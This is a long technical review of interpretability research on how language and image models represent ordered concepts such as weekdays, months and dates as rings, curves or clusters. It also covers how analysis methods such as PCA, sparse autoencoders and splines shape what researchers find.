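Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how a shortage of dimensions can produce a ring. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so some features have to overlap. Prieto and colleagues argue that this overlap can help when features tend to occur together, whereas earlier work treated it mainly as noise to filter out. For example, if "December" appears in a passage, a little activity in the direction for "Christmas"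 is more often right than wrong.

In one experiment, a small network learned to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages and then reconstruct the lists. The months formed a ring, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. In a simpler test with 12 artificial features in a cycle, the ring appeared only when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. The same correlations in the data can lead to a ring or to perpendicular directions, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

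Training that penalises large weights also favours the ring. If 12 features are stored as separate vectors of length 1, the squared weights sum to 12, while projecting them onto a plane reduces the sum to 2. This reduction is worthwhile when the correlations let the plane preserve most of the information.

Rings and maps can also form without correlated data. Another network learned to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still arranged them as a map because the task requires their coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the two directions that encoded the coordinates were left intact, and to 22% when those two were removed. The map therefore reflected the computation, even though it looks much like the maps that correlations produce.

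### A shape that the computation may not follow

If word statistics are enough to produce a ring, the ring can exist in the activations without showing how the network computes anything. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish, for straight lines, between whether a representation forms and whether later layers use it. A probe can test only whether the representation forms.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate half a turn around a ring of months, although a ring seems ideal for this calculation.

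The researchers located the addition at the last token of the question, in layer 18 of 32. The months formed a ring at the token that named the starting month, but no reliable ring for the answer appeared at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The researchers then took the part of the activation that carries the result in month questions and copied it into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases, the model output the number that the month question should have produced, or that number plus 100. It also distinguished sums of 9 from sums of 21, although both correspond to September and would fall on the same point of a 12-month ring.

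The model did use curved representations in the addition. It represented the sum on several circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than a calendar. Altering positions on these circles changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The months do lie on a ring, but guessing the algorithm from that ring alone would have led to the wrong one.

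The calendar ring still affects the model's answers, since Engels and colleagues changed them by moving a day to another position on its ring. That fits with later layers reading the ring as a label and converting the label to a number. Wurgaft and colleagues also found distances along the weekday and month rings closely track distances between the model's output distributions. But a model that learns to predict text will tend to reproduce the text's similarities in its outputs as well as in the ring, so the match alone doesn't show that the model computes by moving along the ring.

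## Does the network use the curve, and is anything represented between neighbouring values?

A path must meet two conditions. Its effect on the output is the easier one to test, because a researcher can put an activation anywhere between two values and see what the network does with it. The other condition, whether ordinary inputs ever produce such activations, requires a search through inputs. Researchers have now tested both conditions for the weekday ring, and they disagree about the result.

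### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues call their method manifold steering. For the weekdays, they took the layer-28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of their 49 arithmetic questions about days, just before the answer. They kept the 64 directions with the most variance and fitted a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) that passes exactly through the seven weekday centroids. The coordinate u gives the position along this curve, and s(u) is the activation at that position.

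To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with 50 points in turn and let the remaining layers run as usual. They compared two routes. If the two days have centroids c₀ and c₁ and coordinates u₀ and u₁, the routes are

straight line: (1 − t) c₀ + t c₁
along the curve: s( (1 − t) u₀ + t u₁ )

where t goes from 0 to 1. Along the curve, the model named the days in order. Along the straight line, its answers jumped, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day.

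The researchers also fitted a curve through the model's average output probabilities for each day, without steering. They then measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The distance between a steered distribution p and the nearest point q on the output curve is

distance = −ln( √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … )

which is 0 if the two are identical. They call the total over a whole path its energy. They also tested whether distances between activations match distances along the output curve.

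| Concept | Correlation with output distances: along the curve | Correlation: straight line | Energy: along the curve | Energy: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve reduced the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average. This is good evidence that the order of the values matters to the output, but weaker evidence that anything is represented between them. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should output those days even if the seven centroids were the only meaningful points. The straight line misses them. On an evenly spaced ring, its midpoint is at 22% of the radius, far from every centroid. Between neighbouring days, the line's midpoint is at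 90% of the radius, so the two routes nearly coincide.

The weekday correlations have a similar weakness. The researchers added four points between each pair of days, but took them from the two fitted curves, so between the centroids they were comparing one interpolation with another.

Steering along the curve changed only the part of the activation in the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of what the question had produced, while straight-line steering replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation. Some of the unrelated tokens may come from this loss of information rather than from the straight route.

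Wurgaft and colleagues then chose 20 output distributions along the output curve between two values and searched for activations that would produce them. For weekdays, the activations followed the fitted ring more closely than they did a straight line (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42). The result was weakest for ages (0.47 against 0.24). But the target distributions were themselves interpolated, so the search shows only that researchers can make the model give intermediate answers, and it doesn't show that any ordinary question does so.

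Another of their experiments is evidence that such shapes are not merely left over from the statistics of the training text. They assigned nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. The training text doesn't arrange these nouns in a grid, but their centroids formed a curved sheet that preserved the grid's order. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions horizontally across the grid, with little vertical change.

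The clearest case of a path is the image network that follows a car in a valley. The researchers steered its activation from a position near the bottom of the valley to one near the top of the hill. When they steered along the curve, the network's pictures showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, but when they steered along the straight line, the car was blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination. Since the car can stop anywhere, ordinary pictures also produce the activations in between. The network's pictures are better evidence than the near-perfect correlation between activation and output distances, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for position from each activation's distance to the position centroids, which built in some agreement.

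### Early Monday and late Monday

Weekdays have no such intermediate inputs, so Engels and colleagues wrote some. Their phrases for early and late Monday moved the activation in Mistral 7B towards the neighbouring days, and "morning" and "evening" had similar effects. But the researchers only plotted the shifts, and did not check whether unrelated words also move the activation or whether later layers use the shifts.

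Researchers tested how Mistral responds to points away from the seven weekday positions on the ring. In layer 5, they placed the activation at 100 angles and 21 distances from the ring's centre, and recorded the most likely answer to a weekday question each time. The answer depended mainly on the angle. But the most likely answer is always a single token, which changes abruptly even if the probabilities shift gradually, so the experiment could not distinguish a continuous ring from seven sectors.

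### Plateaus around real activations

Gupta and colleagues approached the question through activation plateaus, regions of hidden space where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word. For each pair they recorded the two activations A and B after the first layer, then moved in 50 steps along the straight line from A to B. If F(x) is the final-layer activation that results from starting at x, the change in output is

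d(α) = | F( A + α(B − A) ) − F(A) |

where α goes from 0 to 1. One pair began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in". For dissimilar prompts like these, the output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply, and then stayed nearly constant again. For two prompts about a cloud of "mist" or "dust", it changed at an almost steady rate. The researchers concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and similar ones share a region.

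Untrained networks showed no plateaus. The plateaus appeared during training and had sharper edges in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families of language models, but not in Google's Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect in GPT-2 Large in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*. The plateaus were flatter and their edges sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. When they froze the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, the plateaus disappeared. Freezing the attention blocks made little difference.

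A simple calculation shows how layers can sharpen the boundary between two values. Suppose each layer takes a point that is a fraction x of the way from Monday to Tuesday and moves it to 3x² − 2x³. The midpoint stays where it is, but a point 40% of the way moves to 35% after one layer, then to 28%, 20%, 10% and 3% after the next four. The first layer hardly changes the spacing, but after five layers a steady movement from Monday to Tuesday has become a step at the midpoint.

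Plateaus may therefore help to identify activations that occur naturally. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this use. It describes artificial activations, built from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary directions, that lacked the plateaus found around real ones. But if a concept varies along a curve, moving along the curve has to change the output, so we should not expect a plateau in that direction. A better sign of continuity would be an output that changes at a similar rate everywhere along the curve.

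### Seven steps around the ring

For their main test, Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but at the weekday token in layer 2. They put each of the seven days into 20 ordinary sentences instead of arithmetic questions. To steer a sentence about day s to position u on the ring, they replaced its activation a with

x = a + s(u) − cₛ

where s(u) is again the point on the fitted ring and cₛ is the centroid of the sentence's own day. This keeps whatever else the activation contains.

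Gupta and colleagues found that the steps at layer 2 were flat near each day and steep between days, and that this unevenness grew through the later layers. They concluded that the smooth changes in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment depended on steering at layer 28, after which few layers remained to sharpen the differences.

The two experiments also steered different things, because the ring encodes the day named in the question at the weekday token and the answer at the last token. For a closer comparison, Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 again produced steps, and steering the answer at layer 28 again produced a smooth change, so the steps are not specific to the new sentences.

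They also measured local sensitivity with a Jacobian, a table of how much each number at layer 28 changes when each number at layer 2 changes slightly. They combined the sensitivity to changes in all directions into one number by taking the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. On a map of the ring and its surroundings, this number was low in seven regions, one for each day, that extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

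The map exaggerates the contrast. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

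In Llama and Mistral, movement along the ring has a much larger effect at points between days than at the days themselves. The difference is small in other directions, and it is absent in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for steps is strong in two of the three models, but it is modest for the claim that each day sits on a plateau in every direction.

The steps might come from the vocabulary, since the models have tokens for the seven days but none for anything in between. Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday tokens from Llama's output before calculating the probabilities. The total change became much smaller but still had seven peaks. Random sets of other tokens followed the same pattern, so the weekday tokens amplify the effect but don't fully explain it.

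### Clock times between the days

Although the output changes in steps, some inputs could still produce activations on the arcs between neighbouring values. The time of day is the obvious input to test. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the weekday token.

If the ring were a continuous week with each day's centroid at noon, times near midnight should move an activation almost halfway to the next centroid. Neighbouring centroids are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so the shift should be about 22 to 30 degrees. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, in the direction that Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations by similar amounts.

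Llama does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation among the centroids for different hours lies outside the plane of the ring. The direction with the most variance separates the hours and is nearly perpendicular to that plane, at 88 degrees.

The researchers then tested which direction affects the model's predictions. They used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and averaged the predicted hour over 625 ways of writing a time, weighted by their probabilities. Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the direction from "early" to "late", with the component along the ring removed, shifted the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other, so the small effect along the ring was not because the method was too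 weak to change the hour.

This is stronger evidence against a continuous representation of the week than the steps are, because it tests one specific thing the arcs could represent and shows where the model stores that information instead.

### Doubt between two days

The arcs could also represent uncertainty. If a sentence leaves open whether a flight departs on Monday or Tuesday, the activation might lie partway between those for the two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the pair of days, their order and the balance between them, and recorded the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

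Most activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days. As the two days became closer to equally likely, they moved towards the centre of the ring. When the days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. When the other day became more likely, most activations aligned with its spoke and moved outwards again.

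For a sentence about Monday and Wednesday, the mean of the two groups of activations can misleadingly point towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues therefore separated the groups first.

The result held for five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages. But for neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, the spokes were too close together for the groups to separate cleanly. The test is therefore clearer for Monday and Thursday, although we most want to know what lies between neighbouring values.

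### What ordinary text puts in the gaps

Researchers can search ordinary text without first guessing what the arcs might mean. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large set of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799.

At first sight, the gaps between neighbouring days seem to be filled. The clouds for two neighbouring days overlap just enough to form a single peak, because their centres are 0.90 ring radii apart and the rule for two Gaussian clouds requires 0.92 for separate peaks.

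Much of this scatter is unrelated to the day. When the researchers compared seven versions of each excerpt, one for each weekday, the whole ring shifted with the context while the days largely kept their arrangement. Subtracting this shared shift cut the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, so two days need to be only 0.33 radii apart to form separate peaks. If the scatter is Gaussian, the density halfway between two days is about 4% of the density at their centres.

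The subtraction would not have hidden movement round the ring. If a phrase such as "late on" turned all seven days towards their neighbours, their average would stay at the centre, so the turn would remain visible. The researchers found little turning. But contexts that place a day partway to the next may be rare, and a few hundred of them would hardly affect the overall scatter.

It is also unclear whether the network makes a similar correction. Later layers receive one activation, not seven versions of the same sentence. They could use other dimensions to separate the effect of the context from that of the day, but this experiment did not test this.

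### How far the weekday result extends

Both sides accept the circular arrangement but disagree about the curve through the clusters. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which summarizes work by Wurgaft and colleagues, even describes the weekdays as seven clusters in a rough circle.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Nobody knows exactly what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The high sensitivity between days might also be specific to this spline, since another curve through the same centroids would cross different regions. In that case, the spline would be a poor route for steering, but a better one might exist.

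The most important limit is the choice of concept, because weekdays are discrete, so their representations are especially likely to look discrete. The results for time and doubt make a continuous weekday ring unlikely in Llama 3.1 8B. For release dates or distances, researchers could fit a curve to some of the values and check whether inputs with the omitted values land on it. Weekdays do not allow this test, because there are no further days to leave out.

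### When the network has a ring but computes with something else

A network might not use a curve in a particular calculation, even if every point on the curve had a meaning. For example, Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers instead of using their curve.

Feucht and colleagues located the addition by copying parts of activations between prompts. For each kind of question, they searched for a small subspace that contained the starting value, the amount to add or the answer. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately. Just after it, they could no longer do this cleanly, but they could change the answer. They found the same transition for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

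If all these questions share one mechanism, the state produced by a plain sum should also work in a calendar question. When the researchers copied the state produced by "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Across months, weekdays and hours, such copies produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

Copying in the other direction helped explain some of the model's mistakes. The right answer to "twenty months after October" is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, and 30 months is two years and six months. In 63% of tests with months questions the model got wrong, the copied state still contained the correct sum. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

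Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP block, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all the others in the block to zero gave an accuracy of 86%.

Each group of neurons places the sum on a circle with a different period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which lies at 0, 144, 72 and 36 degrees on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The number 2 lies at the same four angles, so the model needs circles with longer periods to tell 2 from 22. The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. Switching off just the two neurons that distinguish odd from even shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

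The researchers had to enlarge these circles tenfold to change the answers by steering them, which suggests that other parts of the activation also matter. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not trace how the model turns 14 into February.

A simpler way to test whether the network uses a shape is to damage the subspace that contains it. In *Shape Happens*, an earlier version of their paper on candidate shapes, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspace they had identified for expressions of time. Accuracy fell from 81% to 45%, while noise in random subspaces changed it by about half a percentage point. This shows that the model depends on information in that subspace, but not whether the points between clusters mean anything, because noise can push an activation from one cluster into another.

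### A sphere and a helix that the network first ignored

A small experiment with a text classifier distinguishes more directly between a shape being present and the network using it, because the experimenter chose the shape before training. The classifier had to detect eight features in a text, including one called "country". The experimenter reserved three of the 64 numbers in a hidden layer for this feature and trained the network to arrange them in the chosen shape.

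In one version, texts with the feature lay close to an inner sphere and texts without it lay close to an outer one. In the other, the two groups differed in their distance from the central line of a helix. The shapes formed almost perfectly. Given one text with the feature and one without, distance alone was enough to tell which was which in more than 99.9% of pairs.

The network hardly used the three numbers. Moving them from a typical "no country" position to a typical "country" position multiplied the odds of that answer by only 1.02 for the sphere and 1.04 for the helix. The final layers relied on the other 61 numbers, which also contained the feature.

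The experimenter then changed the training to reward the final layers for following the shape and to remove the feature from the other numbers. The same movement now multiplied the odds by about 33 for the sphere and 15 for the helix. When the three numbers were set to zero, the network could detect the feature almost no better than by guessing. The other numbers still contained traces of the feature, and performance averaged over all eight features fell slightly.

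In both versions, moving gradually from the inner to the outer distance lowered the score for "country" at every step. The feature has only two values, present and absent, so the points in between did not represent an intermediate value. A gradual change in output near the end of a network, such as the one at layer 28 of Llama, can therefore occur even if the points in between represent nothing intermediate.

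## How the method of analysis affects the shape that is found

Researchers see the shapes in hidden space only after a method has simplified the activations, and every such method makes assumptions. Some methods tend to draw smooth curves even through separate points, while others cut a continuous curve into pieces.

### Horseshoes from principal component analysis

Most plots of activations come from principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. A plot of the first two components keeps as much of the variance as a flat picture can.

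For ordered values, this picture is often an arc, and it takes very little to produce one. Suppose five values have activations of length 1. Neighbours have a dot product of 0.5 and all other pairs have a dot product of 0. Neighbours are then 1 apart and every other pair is 1.41 apart, so value 1 is exactly as far from value 3 as from value 5. PCA places them as follows:

| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
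|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Second component | 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.72 | −0.14 | 0.50 |

The points form a U with the values in order, and the plot captures 80% of the variance. The two ends now look closer together (1.22) than values 1 and 3 (1.36). The data are five points with nothing between them, although a reader could easily imagine a path through the U.

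Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect, which *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* describes as a linear gradient that appears as a curve. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained it using votes in the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance d between each pair of 401 members as the share of 669 roll calls on which the two disagreed. They converted d to 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which levels off as d grows, because they trusted small distances more than large ones. Multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that works from distances, then produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

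Their theory starts with legislators spaced evenly along a line, at positions x from 0 to 1. After the conversion, the two leading coordinates are proportional to

sin( 3.67 (x − ½) ) and cos( 6.39 (x − ½) )

with the angles in radians. The second coordinate looks like a second political dimension, but it depends only on x.

Researchers disagree about whether to call the horseshoe an artefact. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data*, which concerns gene activity in single cells, argues that it is meaningful. Simulated data in which each cell resembled its neighbours produced a horseshoe, while data with separate blocks did not. The five-point example supports part of this argument. Its points do not lie on a straight line, since values 1 and 3 are not 2 apart, and no U would stand out if every pair were equally similar. A horseshoe is therefore evidence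 against clusters that are all equally far from one another, but not against clusters that follow an order, such as the weekdays.

The components alone give even less information about shape than the plot. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, show three datasets with the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, several Gaussian clouds and the outline of a dinosaur drawn as one line. These are easy to tell apart by looking at the points in two dimensions, but a researcher working in thousands of dimensions who reports only the components, or the share of variance they contain, could mistake one shape for another.

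### Averages and the curves drawn through them

This problem occurs in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026), a study of ordered quantities in three open-weight models. One of these quantities was bracket depth, the number of brackets that enclose a token, from 0 to 10. Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations for each bracket depth and applied PCA to the averages. In the middle and late layers, one component accounted for more than 90% of the variance, and they concluded that bracket depth lies on a one-dimensional manifold.

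However, in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and the average for depth 0 is far from them. One distant point and a tight group always lie close to a single line, so the 90% would be much the same if the network mainly distinguished tokens outside all brackets from tokens inside them. The activations do contain more than that distinction, because a classifier identified the exact depth of new tokens 53% to 57% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. But this accuracy doesn't show that the depths follow one another along a curve.

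Bassi and Tomar also point out that averaging hides separate groups within one value. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of doubt between two days by separating the groups first.

Fitting a spline also assumes that the shape is smooth between centroids. The weekday spline of Wurgaft and colleagues passes through every centroid by construction, and the thin-plate spline they used for their 5 × 5 grid of words is the surface through the given points that bends least. The smoothness therefore comes from the formula. Even if a curve fitted to every second age passed through the centroids of the ages left out, each age could still form a separate cluster.

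### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

A sparse autoencoder has the opposite bias. It rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of directions d from its dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The weights z cannot be negative, and only a few are above zero for any one input. This suits a concept that has one direction and is present to varying degrees.

Suppose instead that the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time. The largest error is 0.71 with four evenly spaced directions, 0.26 with 12, and 0.09 with 36. Training penalizes error, which pushes the autoencoder toward dividing the circle into many pieces, each of which looks like a separate concept. If it can use two directions at a time, four directions at right angles reproduce every point exactly.

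Bhalla and colleagues generalised this idea. They model an activation as a sum of points,

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

with one point from the manifold of each concept present in the input. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis. An autoencoder then has two ideal ways to describe a manifold. In "capture", a small fixed group of directions spans the whole manifold, and the same group is used for every point on it. In "shattering", each direction covers its own stretch, like a tile. Between the two lies "dilution", in which many directions cover overlapping stretches and no small group is enough.

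In one experiment, autoencoders with 512 directions were trained on artificial activations built from 48 known manifolds of eight types, including circles, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The shapes found in the same data depended on how many directions could be active at once. With few active directions, the manifolds shattered. The autoencoders captured them best with about four, and larger numbers led to dilution.

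Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. To reconstruct each concept's manifold, they added directions one at a time, always choosing the most useful one next. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. When the concept was the year, some directions responded to a particular decade, and others responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives temperature as another example, with one direction for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

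The type of autoencoder also affected where the pieces met. In the space around the weekday ring, one type divided the days by angle and another by flat borders. An autoencoder can produce a direction that responds only to Tuesday even from an unbroken ring, so such a direction is weak evidence that Tuesday forms a separate cluster.

#### Putting the pieces back together

Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup the directions by recording which were active together. They set sᵢ to +1 if direction i is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

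p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The term hᵢ accounts for how often a direction is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two directions tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative if they exclude each other, as tiles do. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two directions belong to the same manifold.

These couplings clearly separated colours, days and temperature, but the angle between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday ring, did not. The comparison was small, with only three directions per concept. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which the researchers had not looked for. The researchers still consider the method a workaround, because directions that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

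### Blocks instead of single directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) modifies the autoencoder by grouping its directions into blocks, typically of two to four. In these block-sparse featurizers, only a few blocks can be active for one input, but the weights within an active block can take any values, including negative ones, so one block can hold an entire circle. The length of a block's contribution shows how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block shows the concept's value.

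On artificial sums of known manifolds, the three versions of the method recovered each manifold with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Another method, MFA, scored 0.38 because it assigns each activation to a single component. When the researchers let its components add up, the score rose to 0.88. These results show how much it helps to assume that the data are sums of manifolds when they are, as the artificial data were by design. Real activations may not have this structure, and Sarfati and colleagues found that the contributions of a mean and a standard deviation do not simply add.

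In DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in the fewest bits. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. Fel and colleagues also revisited InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which separate neurons respond to curved lines at different angles. Sparse autoencoders had also divided the angles among separate directions, but a single block captured all of them as a closed curve.

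Waves that complete one, two and three cycles per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of that block's variance. Waves can describe any smooth closed curve, so their presence alone means little, as the horseshoe shows. The researchers therefore compared the pattern with a random baseline and found it far from random.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) independently tested the method on 64 straight and 64 curved features, four of which were present in each artificial activation. The table gives the average R².

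| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best regrouping | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Some curved features were also split across two nearly perpendicular blocks, and the features affected changed between training runs. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten runs, so the splits came from training and not from the features' shapes. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features in real image networks were still split among several blocks.

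They also saw the reverse error, in which one three-dimensional block contained as many as three unrelated straight features. A researcher who plotted that block would see a multidimensional shape that belongs to no single concept. Even a correct block identifies only the space that a concept occupies, and the activations inside it could form a path or a row of blobs.

### Comparing several shapes on the same activations

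Tiblias and colleagues test several shapes instead of assuming one. Their method, supervised multidimensional scaling, starts with a formula for how far apart any two values should be. If y is a date expressed as a fraction of the year and δ is the difference between two dates, a circle predicts the distance

d = 2 sin( π × min(δ, 1 − δ) )

while a line predicts δ and clusters predict 0 or 1. The method then searches for a linear projection W, usually to three dimensions, in which the distances between activations match the prediction. It measures the remaining error on new activations:

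stress = Σ ( |W(xᵢ − xⱼ)| − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A lower stress means a better fit. The researchers compared seven shapes in eight language models, using short stories about three people and questions about time. At the end of the question, dates formed a circle when the task was to identify who did something first. When the task was to identify who was born in a particular season, clusters fitted best in all eight models. Intervals such as "every day" or "every six years" fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, though the researchers' choice of intervals with roughly that spacing may have influenced the result.

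The contrast between dates and seasons is good evidence that the task affects the shape, because both analyses used the same candidate shapes. Random labels fitted much worse than real ones, so the projection cannot impose an arbitrary shape on the data. But the scores for different shapes were often close, and establishing a ranking took 500 rounds of resampling. The best-scoring shape is also only the best of those tested, and there may be another shape in the dimensions that the projection discards.

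The "cluster" candidate requires all clusters to be equally far apart, so seven tight clusters arranged in calendar order around a ring would fit the "circle" candidate much better. The circle can therefore be the best fit even if the spaces between the values are empty.

### Searching for every readable function

Modell's manifold probe does not need a list of shapes. For a concept value z and an activation x, it looks for a function f and a linear readout w · x + b that agree as closely as possible:

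minimise Σ ( f(z) − w · x − b )² + λ₁ |w|² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

Requiring f to have a variance of 1 excludes the trivial answer f = 0. After finding one function, the probe searches for another uncorrelated with it, and continues until the readouts no longer work on new data. It then estimates the direction in which each function moves the activation, and adds these movements together to draw the manifold.

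The probe can tell a curve from a straight line, as it did for release dates, but it is less suited to telling a curve from ordered clusters. Clusters would produce functions that jump from one level to the next, and the last term penalises sharp changes. For release dates, Modell allowed about four adjustable points per year, so the functions could have followed a jump between decades if it was strong enough in the data, although noise would make such a jump look gradual.

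The probe also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. If most of the older works in a dataset were books and most of the newer ones were songs, the difference between books and songs would become part of the curve for time. Modell adds that the probe may need tens of thousands of examples for large models.

A curve found this way can also appear in layers where the model no longer uses it. In Llama 2 7B, the release dates could be read about as accurately from the later layers as from the middle ones. But from layer 20 onwards, moving the activation along the curve no longer changed the model's answers, probably because the model had already copied the date to later tokens.

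### Changing one variable at a time

Controlled sweeps vary one concept and hold everything else fixed, so they make the fewest assumptions about shape. Using such sweeps, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports an open arc for the robot's wrist angle. Averaging or a correlated concept cannot explain this arc, and sweeps in 64 simulated houses gave the same kind of shape.

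The same activations also show how easily an analysis tool can change the shape that is found. To steer the wrist angle, the researchers wanted every rotation to be the same operation, so they trained a small autoencoder to map the activations onto an exact circle. It did so even though the ends of the original arc lie far apart. The training required a circle, so anyone who saw only the autoencoder's output would wrongly conclude that the network's own activations form one.

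A sweep cannot show how many density peaks ordinary activations have, because the experimenter decides how often each value occurs. It can show whether the activation moves steadily or in jumps if the sweep's steps are small enough. A sweep of wrist angle in steps of 9 degrees would miss clusters that each cover 10 degrees.

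## Does curvature fall or rise with depth?

Some measurements show curvature falling with depth, but others show it rising more than ten-thousandfold. A fall fits a popular account of deep learning, in which each layer unfolds the data a little, so that a set of photographs starts out on a crumpled surface in pixel space and lies on an almost flat one near the output. Much of the disagreement between measurements comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

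### The unfolding conjecture

In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) conjectured that deeper layers unfold the surfaces near which data concentrate. If a layer gives an object's identity, pose and lighting separate coordinates, a change of lighting moves the activation in a straight line. Almost any combination of typical coordinate values then corresponds to a realistic picture. By contrast, averaging two photographs pixel by pixel usually produces something like a double exposure.

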